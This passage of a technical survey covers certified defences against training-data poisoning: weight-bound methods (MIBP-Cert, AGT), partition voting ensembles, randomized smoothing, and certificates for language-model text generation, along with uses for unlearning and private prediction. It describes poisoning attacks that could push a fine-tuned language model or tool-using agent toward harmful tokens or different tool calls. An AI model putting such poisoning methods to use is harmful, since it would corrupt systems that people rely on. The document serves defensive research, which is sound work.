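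They show that training moves each setting of the weights towards its optimum if the loss is convex. But the method also fits a new box around the possible weights after every step, and this can widen the bounds. Suppose a linear model has three strongly correlated inputs, and each step replaces each weight with 0.9 times its old value, minus 0.09 times each of the other two, plus a constant. Every training run converges. But if all three intervals have width W, the exact range of each new weight is 0.9W + 0.09W + 0.09W = 1.08W wide. The boxes therefore grow by 8% per step even when each step is solved exactly, compared with 28% under interval arithmetic.

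### Results on small datasets

The table shows certified accuracy on Two-Moons when every training point can change by up to ε. The test inputs for MIBP-Cert are unchanged.

| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| AGT with intervals and CROWN | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The exact solver makes no difference for small changes but adds about ten percentage points for the largest. FullCert's figures come from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training points instead of 100, so the comparison is only approximate. FullCert also reports 79.0% at an ε of 0.01 for networks with 30 neurons per hidden layer.

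Lorenz and colleagues also describe MIBP-Cert's results as much more stable, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 compared with 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert. The two sets of figures seem to be in different units. With 200 test points, each run's accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, so runs that average 83.3% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 points. MIBP-Cert's figures are probably fractions, which would make them 5 to 6 percentage points. In that case, its results varied less than FullCert's only at the largest ε.

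On a two-class version of the Iris flower dataset, MIBP-Cert certified every test flower for changes of 0.1, while FullCert certified 88%. For changes of 0.3, MIBP-Cert certified 40% and FullCert 20%. On the full three-class dataset, the gap was only four percentage points, or one flower out of 25. For breast cancer diagnosis from 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases for changes of 0.001 and FullCert 83%. For changes of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

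### Missing and biased survey answers

A solver can also handle changes that intervals describe poorly. Suppose a survey dataset records each possible answer to a question as 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise. If a person's answer is missing, giving each of these numbers the interval [0, 1] would allow the person to choose every answer at once. MIBP-Cert can require exactly one of the numbers to be 1.

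Lorenz and colleagues used this on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, with a model that predicts how often a person visits the doctor. They assumed different errors in the training data and checked which test predictions those errors could have changed.

| Possible errors in the training data | Predictions that cannot change | Predictions proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% |
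| Missing mental health answers | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Missing answers to any question | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| Mental health overstated by up to one level | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The model isn't very accurate even with perfect data, but the certificates measure the effect of bad answers separately. Missing mental health answers could have changed only one of about 71 test predictions, while answers that overstated mental health could have changed six. For a researcher using this survey, biased answers are therefore a bigger concern than missing ones.

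### Encoding several steps at once

MIBP-Cert discards all relations between the weights after each step. In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues tested how much tighter the bounds become when one optimization problem covers several steps. They trained a linear classifier on 128 points of half-moons data (the same crescent shapes). Its inputs were cubic combinations of the two coordinates, which gave it ten parameters. Training took 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label.

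MIBP-Cert's exact encoding keeps both the products of unknowns and the yes-or-no choices, such as whether to flip a label. The versions that need less computation replace the products with McCormick envelopes, let the choices take fractional values, or do both. The next table shows the total width of the ten final intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets. For comparison, IBP gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

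| Steps per problem | Both relaxed | Only products exact | Only choices exact | Both exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (all) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

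Solving each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, reduces the width from 339.7 to 198.5. Most of the further reduction, to 15.3, comes from not enclosing the weights in a new box between steps. Solving several steps as one problem preserves the relations between weights. It also holds the attacker to one flipped label across those steps, instead of allowing a different one in each new problem. Exact single steps would probably help more in a deeper network, because intervals lose more precision in each pass through it.

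Keeping the yes-or-no choices exact matters much more than keeping the products exact. If a choice can be fractional, the attacker can flip a small part of many labels instead of the whole of one. Replacing the products with envelopes only increases the total width from 15.3 to 16.6 when one problem covers all 14 steps.

Encoding all 14 steps exactly was also much faster than splitting them into groups of three, five or seven. This is probably because the full problem starts from known weights, so choosing a label to flip determines everything that follows, whereas later groups start from a box with infinitely many possible weights. Each problem had a one-hour time limit, and a solver that runs out of time returns a looser bound. This may explain why groups of seven steps gave wider intervals than groups of five.

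If an attacker can flip only one label, there are just 128 possible attacks, and it is easy to train a model for each. Sosnin and colleagues did this and found that each endpoint of the exact intervals matches the result of some flip. Solvers are more useful when there are too many possible attacks to try, for example when features can change continuously.

### Including the test in the problem

Exact intervals are still somewhat loose, because the highest value of one weight and the lowest value of another may require different flips. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed the final box too. They encode the data changes, all of training and the test predictions in a single optimization problem, and the solver searches for the attack that causes the most test errors. Unlike the interval methods, this one is complete as well as sound.

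If the solver runs out of time, its upper bound on the number of errors is still a valid certificate, and the best attack it has found is a real attack. On half-moons data with 100 training points, it proved within an hour which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels, though there are 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100. With six or more flips, it gave only a bound. Earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of test points in all the paper's settings, and Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets.

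The solver can also find an optimal attack. For a model of diabetes progression trained on 320 patients, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to keep the training loss high. The best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

### How the groups compare their methods

Each group describes the other's work as more limited. Lorenz and colleagues say that MIBP-Cert, unlike AGT, offers complex constraints, categorical features and stable bounds. Sosnin and colleagues call FullCert and MIBP-Cert a subset of AGT, because those methods assume small changes to every training point and MIBP-Cert encodes only one step at a time.

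MIBP-Cert's definition of an attack can limit how many points are changed, but the limit covers the whole dataset only if training uses all of it in a single batch. AGT's optimization version keeps the yes-or-no choices that categorical data need, but its published experiments don't include anything like the health survey. Lorenz and colleagues considered linking the exact encodings of all the steps and judged it infeasible in practice, but Sosnin and colleagues showed that it is possible for ten parameters.

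### What limits the size of the model

MIBP-Cert's network for Two-Moons had 102 parameters, and each training step used all 100 points. At the smallest ε, a step took 19 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. Training typically lasted only five to ten steps. Increasing the number of parameters from about 50 to 150 made the first step 22 times slower. Larger perturbations also leave more ReLUs undecided, so the solver has to explore more branches. In the first two steps, it explored 116 branches for an ε of 0.01 and 174,552 for an ε of 0.1.

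The small image classifier with 101,770 weights and biases would require solving more than 200,000 optimization problems per step. Encoding all of training at once avoids repeating them at every step but makes each problem much larger, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of ReLU, training point and step. For AGT's household electricity network, with 50 hidden neurons, batches of 10,000 and about 200 steps, that is roughly 100 million variables. Replacing the products with linear inequalities simplifies each constraint but adds a variable for every combination of weight, training point and step.

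The exact method from 2026 has so far handled only linear models. Lorenz and colleagues suggest using exact bounds selectively and faster approximations elsewhere. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), which builds on AGT, still explains the method using IBP but notes that tighter relaxations would also work.

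## Poisoning certificates from weight bounds and from voting ensembles compared

Weight bounds loosen because the attacker's influence spreads to every weight and grows with each training step. A voting ensemble limits that influence by training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote. Each poisoned point can then affect only one model, and the owner doesn't have to calculate how.

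### Deep partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a certificate. A fixed rule assigns each training point to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder. The assignment depends only on the point itself, so adding or removing one point can't move any other point to a different part. The owner trains one model on each part, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

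Adding or removing a point changes one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote goes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning class c has n_c votes, the prediction survives

⌊ ( n_c − max_{c′≠c} ( n_{c′} + t_{c′} ) ) / 2 ⌋

insertions or deletions. Here t_{c′} is 1 if class c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

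Suppose 25 models choose between three classes. Class 1 gets 15 votes, class 0 gets 9 and class 2 gets 1. Class 0 would win a tie with class 1, so the formula adds 1 to class 0's votes and gives (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. Two changes leave class 1 ahead by at least 13 to 11, but a third can make it 12 to 12, and class 0 wins. If class 2 had 9 votes and class 0 had 1, class 1 would win a tie with class 2 and the certificate would be 3.

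Replacing a point counts as a deletion plus an insertion. The new version may belong to a different part, so one replacement can change two votes. A certificate of 3 therefore covers three added points or three removed ones, but only one replaced point.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version to defend against attackers who can change only labels. It sorts the images without looking at their labels and assigns them to parts by position, so flipping a label affects only one part. Because the attacker can't change the images, a network can first learn features from all of them without labels, and each model then learns only to classify those features.

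The table shows their results. Its last column gives the number of changes that half of the test images provably withstand. These changes are insertions and deletions in the general version and flipped labels in the other.

| Dataset and version | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, general | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, general | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
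| MNIST, labels only | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, but more parts leave each model with less data. On MNIST this does little harm, and an ensemble of 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, still reaches 93% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the general version loses much of its accuracy and withstands only nine changes among 50,000 images, or four replaced images. Learning features from all the images avoids most of the loss, but this works only if the attacker can't change the images.

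### Getting more from the same votes

In the basic scheme, an attacker can always target models that voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this harder by giving each point to several models. It splits the data into kd small buckets and copies each bucket into d of kd training sets. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each point still reaches 1/k of the models. But the attacker can no longer target models individually, because a poisoned point reaches all d models trained on its bucket, and some of them may not have voted for the winner.

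For example, suppose six models trained on separate parts cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, bird and fish. One poisoned point can switch a vote from cat to dog and create a tie at two votes, which cat may lose. With d = 2 there are twelve models, and the same proportions give six votes for cat and two for each other animal. Suppose each point reaches one model that voted for cat and one that didn't. The attacker can reduce cat's four-vote lead over dog by two votes through the first model and by at most one through the second, so cat still wins.

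This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on German traffic signs. Those gains required 32 times as many models, or 38,400 for MNIST.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting instead of more models. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first voted for other classes still affect the result.

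Suppose eleven models cast five votes for cat, four for dog and one each for bird and fish. In an ordinary election, one changed vote could make dog win. If the bird and fish models both score cat above dog, cat wins a run-off between the two by seven to four, and one change leaves it ahead by six to five. The attacker could also try to push cat out in the first round or get a stronger rival into the second. The certificate is one less than the smallest number of changes that would make any of these attacks succeed.

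On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the run-off certified more images than finite aggregation did against attacks of 15 or more changes, with 1/32 of the training compute. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it also counts the preferences of models that misclassified the input.

Rezaei and colleagues report a much larger gain from training each part's model several times with different random seeds and averaging the scores. With 32 seeds and a run-off, they certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation. The run-off contributed at most 3.7 points. The 32-seed result is odd, though, because 16 seeds gave only 27.5%, and going from 16 to 32 seeds made almost no difference on traffic signs.

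*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for every possible learning method. If a task needs at least n clean examples for accurate predictions, the largest number of poisoned examples that a dataset of N examples can withstand is proportional to N/n. Intuitively, the data contain only N/n separate groups large enough to learn from. Partition voting can use these groups and works until nearly half of them are poisoned. The paper concludes that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting and finite aggregation come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as their models learn from as few examples as possible. Better vote counting can then improve only the constant, while models that need less data raise the limit itself.

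### What each certificate covers

AGT certifies one planned training run of a single model, whereas voting certifies an ensemble that the owner has to build, store and run in place of that model. The ensemble can be quick to train because each model is trained on little data. Rezaei and colleagues trained 250 CIFAR-10 models in about three hours on one GPU. But every prediction requires running all k models.

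Voting treats a small change to a point the same as a completely new point, so it works well against large changes to a few points, including added points. But if an attacker can slightly alter every training image, as FullCert assumes, every model may change and voting gives no guarantee. AGT can still give informative bounds in that case. It can also bound a numerical prediction such as a steering angle, while these voting methods need a fixed list of classes.

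AGT assumes that training uses fixed initial weights, hyperparameters and data order, whereas voting requires each model to depend only on which points are in its part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seeds. The voting certificate then holds for any architecture and any number of training steps. Like AGT's certificates for altered or substituted points, it also applies if the owner's data are already poisoned, because removing the poisoned points counts as a set of deletions.

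For a backdoor, the owner can calculate the vote gap on the input that contains the trigger. A large gap shows that poisoning didn't cause the prediction, whatever the trigger looks like, including a white square in one corner of an image. But the trigger might fool clean models too, so *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes that a trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. AGT doesn't need this assumption because it also bounds the output over all allowed triggers, though this made its backdoor certificates weak.

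### The comparison on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared the two methods in the 2025 paper on AGT, using flipped labels on MNIST. The ensemble had 3,000 models and needed about 20 hours, while AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds. The ensemble's guarantees were stronger in every setting they tested.

The ensemble's curve in this comparison comes from Levine and Feizi's paper, not from a new training run. The ensemble used features from a network trained on all the unlabelled images, whereas AGT used principal component analysis to reduce each image to 32 numbers. This reduction is sound because the attacker can't change the images. Part of the difference in certified accuracy may therefore come from the features.

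The 20-hour figure is based on 0.4 minutes per model. Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes for the label-flipping version with 3,000 parts, or eight hours in total on one GPU, not counting the feature network. The models can also be trained in parallel. AGT still takes far less compute, and it produces one small model to run instead of 3,000.

Flipped labels in a ten-class problem are also a hard case for AGT, whereas in partition voting a flip changes at most one vote, however many classes there are. The comparison therefore gives good reason to prefer an ensemble against label flipping, but it doesn't show which method is better for regression or for small changes to many points.

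### Random labels and very wide networks

Randomized smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to label flips in 2020, trains on many copies of the data in which each label has flipped at random with probability q. The final prediction is the most common one across the copies. An attacker who flips a few labels beforehand hardly changes the distribution of these noisy copies, so a clear majority survives. If the other classes win with probability at most p, the prediction withstands up to

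ln(4p(1 − p)) / [ 2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)) ]

flips. For p = 0.01, this guarantees 19 flips when q is 0.4 but none when q is 0.1. More noise thus strengthens the guarantee, but it also makes the labels harder to learn from.

For linear models, smoothing uses a formula to compute the certificate without training any copies. This method applies only to linear models and label flips. On MNIST, its accuracy on clean data was below 60%, and it could not certify most images against even 200 flips. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the images against 175 flips, while partition voting certified half against 392. In the MNIST comparison, AGT sometimes beat smoothing when there were few flips.

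Another approach gives exact certificates for extremely wide networks. As a network's layers get wider, its training behaves increasingly like a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training point. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two classes and strong enough regularization, the score is the sum of these similarities, each multiplied by the training point's label of 1 or −1. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels with the largest contributions until the score changes sign.

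If the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, the score is 8. Flipping the first label lowers it to 2, and then flipping either of the next two lowers it to −2. The prediction therefore withstands exactly one flip. Finding this number requires little more than sorting the contributions, whereas an earlier exact method needed a mixed-integer program and could handle only a few hundred training points.

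On CIFAR-10, the method certified some images against up to 1,000 flips, and its certified accuracy was well above AGT's. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide layers. If a network's narrowest layer has w neurons, its output can differ from the infinite-width output by an amount of order ln(w)/√w.

### Combining bounds with votes

Partition voting assumes that a single poisoned point is enough to change a model's vote. Sosnin and colleagues suggested combining AGT with ensembles, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues have since done so for label flips. They calculate how many flips it takes to make each model vote for each other class, then find the smallest set of flips that would change the ensemble's result. They solve this last step, a knapsack problem, in time proportional to the square of the number of models for each class.

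In the 25-model example, the attacker has to change three votes. If each vote takes at least three flips, the attacker needs at least nine, so the ensemble withstands eight flips instead of two.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' main experiments use kernel certificates for the individual models. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images withstood 219 flips with 10 parts, compared with 173 for the same type of model with 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data often did better still, so they question the need for so many parts. But Levine and Feizi's 1,000 simpler models had already withstood 392 flips using features from the same pretrained network. Using few parts may therefore be best for one type of model without giving the best guarantee overall.

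Mohgaonkar and colleagues also ran a version with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, using AGT's weight bounds to certify each one. The bounds substantially improved the ensemble's guarantees when the data was split into few or moderately many parts, but with many parts the results converged to those of plain voting. Splitting the data makes AGT less effective because it forces small batches. With 1,000 parts, each has only 50 CIFAR-10 images, so one flipped label is 2% of the largest possible batch. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider AGT's bounds too loose for their main experiments, especially with many classes.

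*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote-gap theorem to structured data such as graphs, where data points depend on each other. The proof still relies on deterministic training, which guarantees that a model whose training data haven't changed makes the same prediction.

### Certifying generated text

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoning changes an early token, a certificate for a later one no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by extending partition voting, although Wicker also helped develop AGT.

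A voting ensemble has one model trained on each part of the fine-tuning data, and the models vote on every token. Each model receives the text chosen so far before voting on the next token. If an attack is too small to change the outcome of any of the first L votes, the first token stays the same, so the second vote starts from the same text, and likewise up to token L. The certificate for the L-token passage is therefore the smallest of the L single-token certificates.

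Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. A response is stable if poisoning can't change any of its tokens. It is valid if poisoning can't produce a particular harmful token or phrase, though it may still change the wording. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 2 for "Sure" as the first token. Four changed votes are enough to make "I" win, but "Sure" needs six. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, bounds the number of changed votes a harmful token needs to win by tracking how an attacker would move votes to it from the leading tokens.

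One test of validity used an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts, and a language model with a billion parameters was fine-tuned on each. In the median case, an attacker would need 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different valid tool. This is almost the highest value possible with 500 votes, so the models nearly always agreed. The certificate covers whether poisoning can change the choice, not whether the choice is correct, and the models chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

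Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses up to six times faster, because the models share the earlier layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. The models could also generate whole phrases separately and vote once on each. This saves time, but small differences in wording split the vote.

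Certificates for longer text were much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human preferences between pairs of responses, using three language models with one to four billion parameters. With run-off voting, about eight tokens on average stayed fixed under one change to the data, and about one under nine changes. Validity lasted longer, as an attacker with one change could not force a chosen unsafe response to continue for the next 20 to 25 tokens on average. With nine changes, this fell to the next eight or nine tokens.

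With nine changes, the validity figure rises to between 21 and 23 tokens if the attacker has to use the same poisoned dataset against 100 prompts at once. This is an average over the prompts, so it isn't a guarantee for any particular prompt.

The ensembles did better against real attacks than the certificates guarantee. In one test, an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, so they give no protection against poisoning of the data used to train the original language model.

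## Removed records: unlearning and private prediction

Training bounds are also useful when nobody is attacking. A patient may ask a hospital to delete their record, and other patients may worry that a model's answers reveal theirs. Both cases depend on how much a prediction would change if a few training records were different.

### Answering while deletion requests wait

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. But a model trained on a deleted record still reflects it, and retraining after every request takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence with less computation. Exact unlearning produces the model that retraining without the record would have produced. SISA, a well-known exact method, trains each model in an ensemble on a separate part of the data, so the owner retrains only the models that used the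 record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights and gives a statistical guarantee that no outcome is much more or less likely than it would be after retraining.

Sosnin and colleagues propose a use of AGT that fits neither category. While training the model, the owner computes a box that contains the weights training could produce if up to n records were removed. A prediction is certified stable if every network in the box gives the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Retraining without those records would then leave the prediction unchanged, so the model can keep answering that query while up to n deletion requests are pending.

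An AGT certificate gives certainty about individual predictions, unlike approximate unlearning. Existing certificates for approximate unlearning usually bound the distance between the adjusted and retrained weights, which doesn't directly limit how much predictions differ. But with AGT, the weights still reflect the deleted records, so the certificate only lets the owner postpone retraining.

Because AGT assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed data order, the guarantee covers only retraining that keeps both. A certified prediction would have been the same if the deleted records had been missing from the original run, but it could differ in a model retrained with different initial weights or a different data order.

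Unstable predictions need separate treatment. The system could withhold them, but the box was computed from data that included the deleted records, so which predictions it withholds can still depend on those records.

Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, suggest combining the certificates with SISA. Without the certificates, someone could take a SISA ensemble offline by sending enough deletion requests to affect every model. With 20 models and each request affecting one at random, this takes about 72 requests on average. If each model can tolerate ten removals, it takes about 360, at least for queries with stable predictions.

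### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects everyone in the dataset, including people who never ask for deletion. It requires a randomized procedure M to behave almost the same on any two datasets A and B that differ in one record. For every set S of possible outputs,

P( M(A) in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(B) in S ) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small probability of failure. If ε is 0.6 and δ is zero, replacing one person's record can make any output at most 1.82 times as likely.

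DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, meets this requirement by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise to every update. The owner can then publish the weights. In private prediction, which Dwork and Feldman formulated in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018), the owner trains normally, keeps the model secret and adds noise to each answer.

The amount of noise depends on the output's sensitivity. Global sensitivity is the largest change that replacing one record can cause in any dataset. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the global sensitivity is 1. The usual mechanism adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the label and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. At ε = 0.6, this gives the wrong label 37% of the time even if the model is always right.

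Most predictions don't depend on any single record, so this noise seems excessive. But setting the noise by local sensitivity, the most a prediction can change when one record in the owner's actual dataset is replaced, would leak information. Suppose one dataset gets no noise and always gives the label 1, while a neighbouring dataset gets noise and sometimes gives 0. Seeing a 0 would then rule out the first dataset.

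Smooth sensitivity avoids this by also considering more distant datasets. Let A_m be the largest local sensitivity of any dataset within m substitutions of the owner's. The smooth sensitivity is the largest value of e^(−βm) · A_m over all m ≥ 0, where a larger β gives distant datasets less weight. It changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighbouring datasets, so the noise level reveals little.

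### From a certificate to less noise

Calculating smooth sensitivity exactly would require knowing how the model behaves after training on a vast number of datasets, but a stability certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose AGT proves that a binary prediction survives any 10 substitutions. Every dataset up to nine substitutions away then has a local sensitivity of zero, because all its neighbours are within 10 substitutions and give the same label. The first term that can be nonzero is at m = 10. With β = 0.1, smooth sensitivity is therefore at most e^(−1), or about 0.37, compared with a global sensitivity of 1.

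This doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. For differential privacy with δ = 0, Wicker and colleagues use Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values much more often than Laplace noise. Its scale is six times the smooth sensitivity divided by ε, and β can be at most ε/6. The table shows the chance that noise changes the label at ε = 0.6, calculated from these formulas.

| Substitutions certified | Sensitivity bound | Noise | Chance of changing the label |
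|---|---|---|---|
| none (global sensitivity) | 1 | Laplace | 37% |
| 10 | 0.37 | Cauchy | 46% |
| 20 | 0.14 | Cauchy | 39% |
| 30 | 0.050 | Cauchy | 25% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | Cauchy | 4% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | Cauchy | 0.03% |

At this ε, the certificate improves accuracy only if it covers at least 22 substitutions. Beyond that, the error falls quickly.

### Experiments on private prediction

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on three binary classification tasks. The first used 3,000 synthetic points from two clusters and a network with 512 hidden neurons. The sensitivity bound was close to 1 near the boundary between the classes and fell exponentially with distance from it.

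The second task reused the retinal scans and two-stage training from the poisoning experiments, but treated the drusen images as private and the first-stage data as public. After the second stage, accuracy on drusen ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on the gradient clipping. Stronger clipping lowered accuracy but made more predictions stable. For small numbers of changed records, AGT certified well over 90% of the test predictions.

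The third task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The language model GPT-2 turned each review into 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons learned from 40,000 reviews. The network reached nearly 80% accuracy, and AGT certified some predictions against up to 50 changes. The share of certified predictions fell as training continued. A training run took 55 seconds with AGT and 25 seconds without it.

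With noise based on global sensitivity, accuracy on the retinal scans fell rapidly towards 50% as ε decreased. With the certificates, it stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller. Accuracy on the film reviews also stayed high at smaller ε. In some cases, the certificates raised accuracy by more than 25%.

Wicker and colleagues also used the certificates to calculate a smaller ε for answers that already had Laplace noise based on global sensitivity. For a nominal ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, a prediction whose certificate first fails at 50 changes gets an ε of about 0.40. This smaller value applies only to that prediction on that dataset. The whole procedure still has an ε of 1, because the same noise must protect datasets on which the prediction is unstable.

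### Ensembles and private training

Noise based on global sensitivity is a weak baseline when a single model makes the prediction. A common alternative, subsample-and-aggregate, trains models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2018) uses this approach to answer a series of classification queries. As in the voting defences against poisoning, one record affects only one vote. If 100 models vote 80 to 20, Laplace noise at ε = 0.6 changes the result less than one time in a million. AGT's tenfold improvement over a single model with global-sensitivity noise therefore doesn't show that it is better than an ensemble, though AGT lets the owner keep one model trained on all the data.

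Private training also incurs its privacy loss only once, whereas private prediction loses some privacy with every answer. If each answer has an ε of 0.6, simple addition gives a total ε of 60 for 100 answers, which is practically no protection. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) therefore includes the number of predictions among the factors that determine which approach is better. Sosnin and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that private prediction has usually been less accurate than private training for the same privacy.

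With a small δ, privacy loss grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of queries. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) reduces this to a power of the logarithm for some streams of queries, using a method that doesn't rely on weight bounds.

In the published version of the AGT work, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) say that existing private prediction methods often fail to match private training. They report sensitivity bounds that can be orders of magnitude below global sensitivity on medical images and text. Smaller bounds don't by themselves bring private prediction level with private training, because every answer still uses some of the privacy budget.

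### Does the noise level leak information?

The privacy theorem requires an upper bound on smooth sensitivity that changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighbouring datasets. If AGT certified 50 substitutions for one dataset and none for its neighbour, the noise levels would differ greatly and could reveal which dataset the owner had. Sosnin and colleagues omit the limit on the bound's change when they state that any upper bound can set the noise.

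*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers how much the bound can change between neighbouring datasets A and B. Any dataset within n substitutions of A is within n + 1 of B, so the weights reachable from A with n substitutions are also reachable from B with n + 1. If the computed boxes nest in the same way, the number of certified substitutions differs by at most one between A and B, and the bound changes by at most a factor of e^β.

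Soundness alone doesn't guarantee this nesting, although Ghitu and Wicker say that it holds for any sound box. If the true range of a weight is [0.4, 0.6] in both cases, a method could give [0, 1] for A and [0.3, 0.7] for B. Both intervals are sound, but the first doesn't fit inside the second.

For AGT with plain interval arithmetic, the nesting holds. Both runs start from the same weights. If B's box contains A's before a step, B's box gives wider gradient intervals for every record the datasets share. The one record that differs can count as B's extra substitution, whose gradient is already covered by the clipping limit, so B's box still contains A's after the step. This argument doesn't automatically extend to CROWN, which chooses new lines for each interval, or to a solver that may reach its time limit on one dataset but not the other.

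Testing only some values of n can also make the bound jump between neighbouring datasets. Wicker and colleagues recommend running AGT for about ten values, because further runs add little accuracy. Suppose the owner tests 5, 10 and 20. Dataset A passes at 10, while its neighbour B fails at 10 but would pass at 9. Since 9 isn't tested, B's bound is based on 5, and the two bounds differ by a factor of e^(5β). Ghitu and Wicker fill each gap with the result for the next larger tested value, which keeps the upper bound valid but doesn't remove the jump. Testing every value up to a fixed limit removes it. Sosnin and colleagues tested every value from 1 to 15 in an experiment on the half-moons data.

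Moderate jumps in the certified number are harmless for binary labels with Cauchy noise, because the general theorem's bound is very loose in this case. If neighbouring datasets give different labels, neither has a certificate, so both get the same noise. If they give the same label, only the noise scale differs. In either case, the actual privacy loss is at most ε/6 when the certified number changes by at most one. The loss therefore stays within ε even with gaps of up to six between tested values.

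This slack also matters for the 2024 results. The preprint multiplies β by two in the exponent, which gives much less noise than the later formula. For a prediction certified against 50 changes at ε = 0.6, the noise has a 0.02% chance of changing the label with the older formula and a 4% chance with the later one. Sosnin and colleagues give the later formula but reprint the earlier results. The older formula still satisfies the stated ε at this level if the owner tests every value or leaves gaps of no more than three.

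An owner could also use the slack to reduce the noise. Setting β to ε and dividing the noise scale by six still gives a privacy loss of at most ε. In the example with 10 certified substitutions, the chance that the noise changes the label then falls from 46% to 0.3%.

### Numerical predictions and private weights

Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to regression, where the output may have no upper limit and global sensitivity can be infinite. Gradient clipping keeps AGT's weight box finite even if every record changes, so the output range for a given input is finite too. Ghitu and Wicker report that their method beats a private voting ensemble by several orders of magnitude on a toy regression task and on California house prices.

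Cauchy noise remains a disadvantage. By the paper's formula, the range that contains Cauchy noise 95% of the time is narrower than the same range for Laplace noise only if the smooth sensitivity is below about 4% of the global sensitivity. For the 99% range, the limit is about 1.2%.

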